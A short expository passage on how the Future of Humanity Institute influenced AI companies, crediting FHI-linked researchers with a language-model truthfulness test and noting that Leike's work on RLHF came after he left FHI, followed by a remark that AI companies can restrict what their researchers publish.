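Some of this influence on AI companies is well documented. Owain Evans and two of FHI's research scholars helped create a test of whether language models answer truthfully, and Ough reported in 2024 that major developers still used it. Leike helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which companies use to train their main products. He did this after leaving FHI, so the institute deserves credit only for employing him early in his career.

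Researchers at AI companies can study systems that no university could afford to build, but their employers are competing to sell those systems and can decide which findings the researchers may publish.
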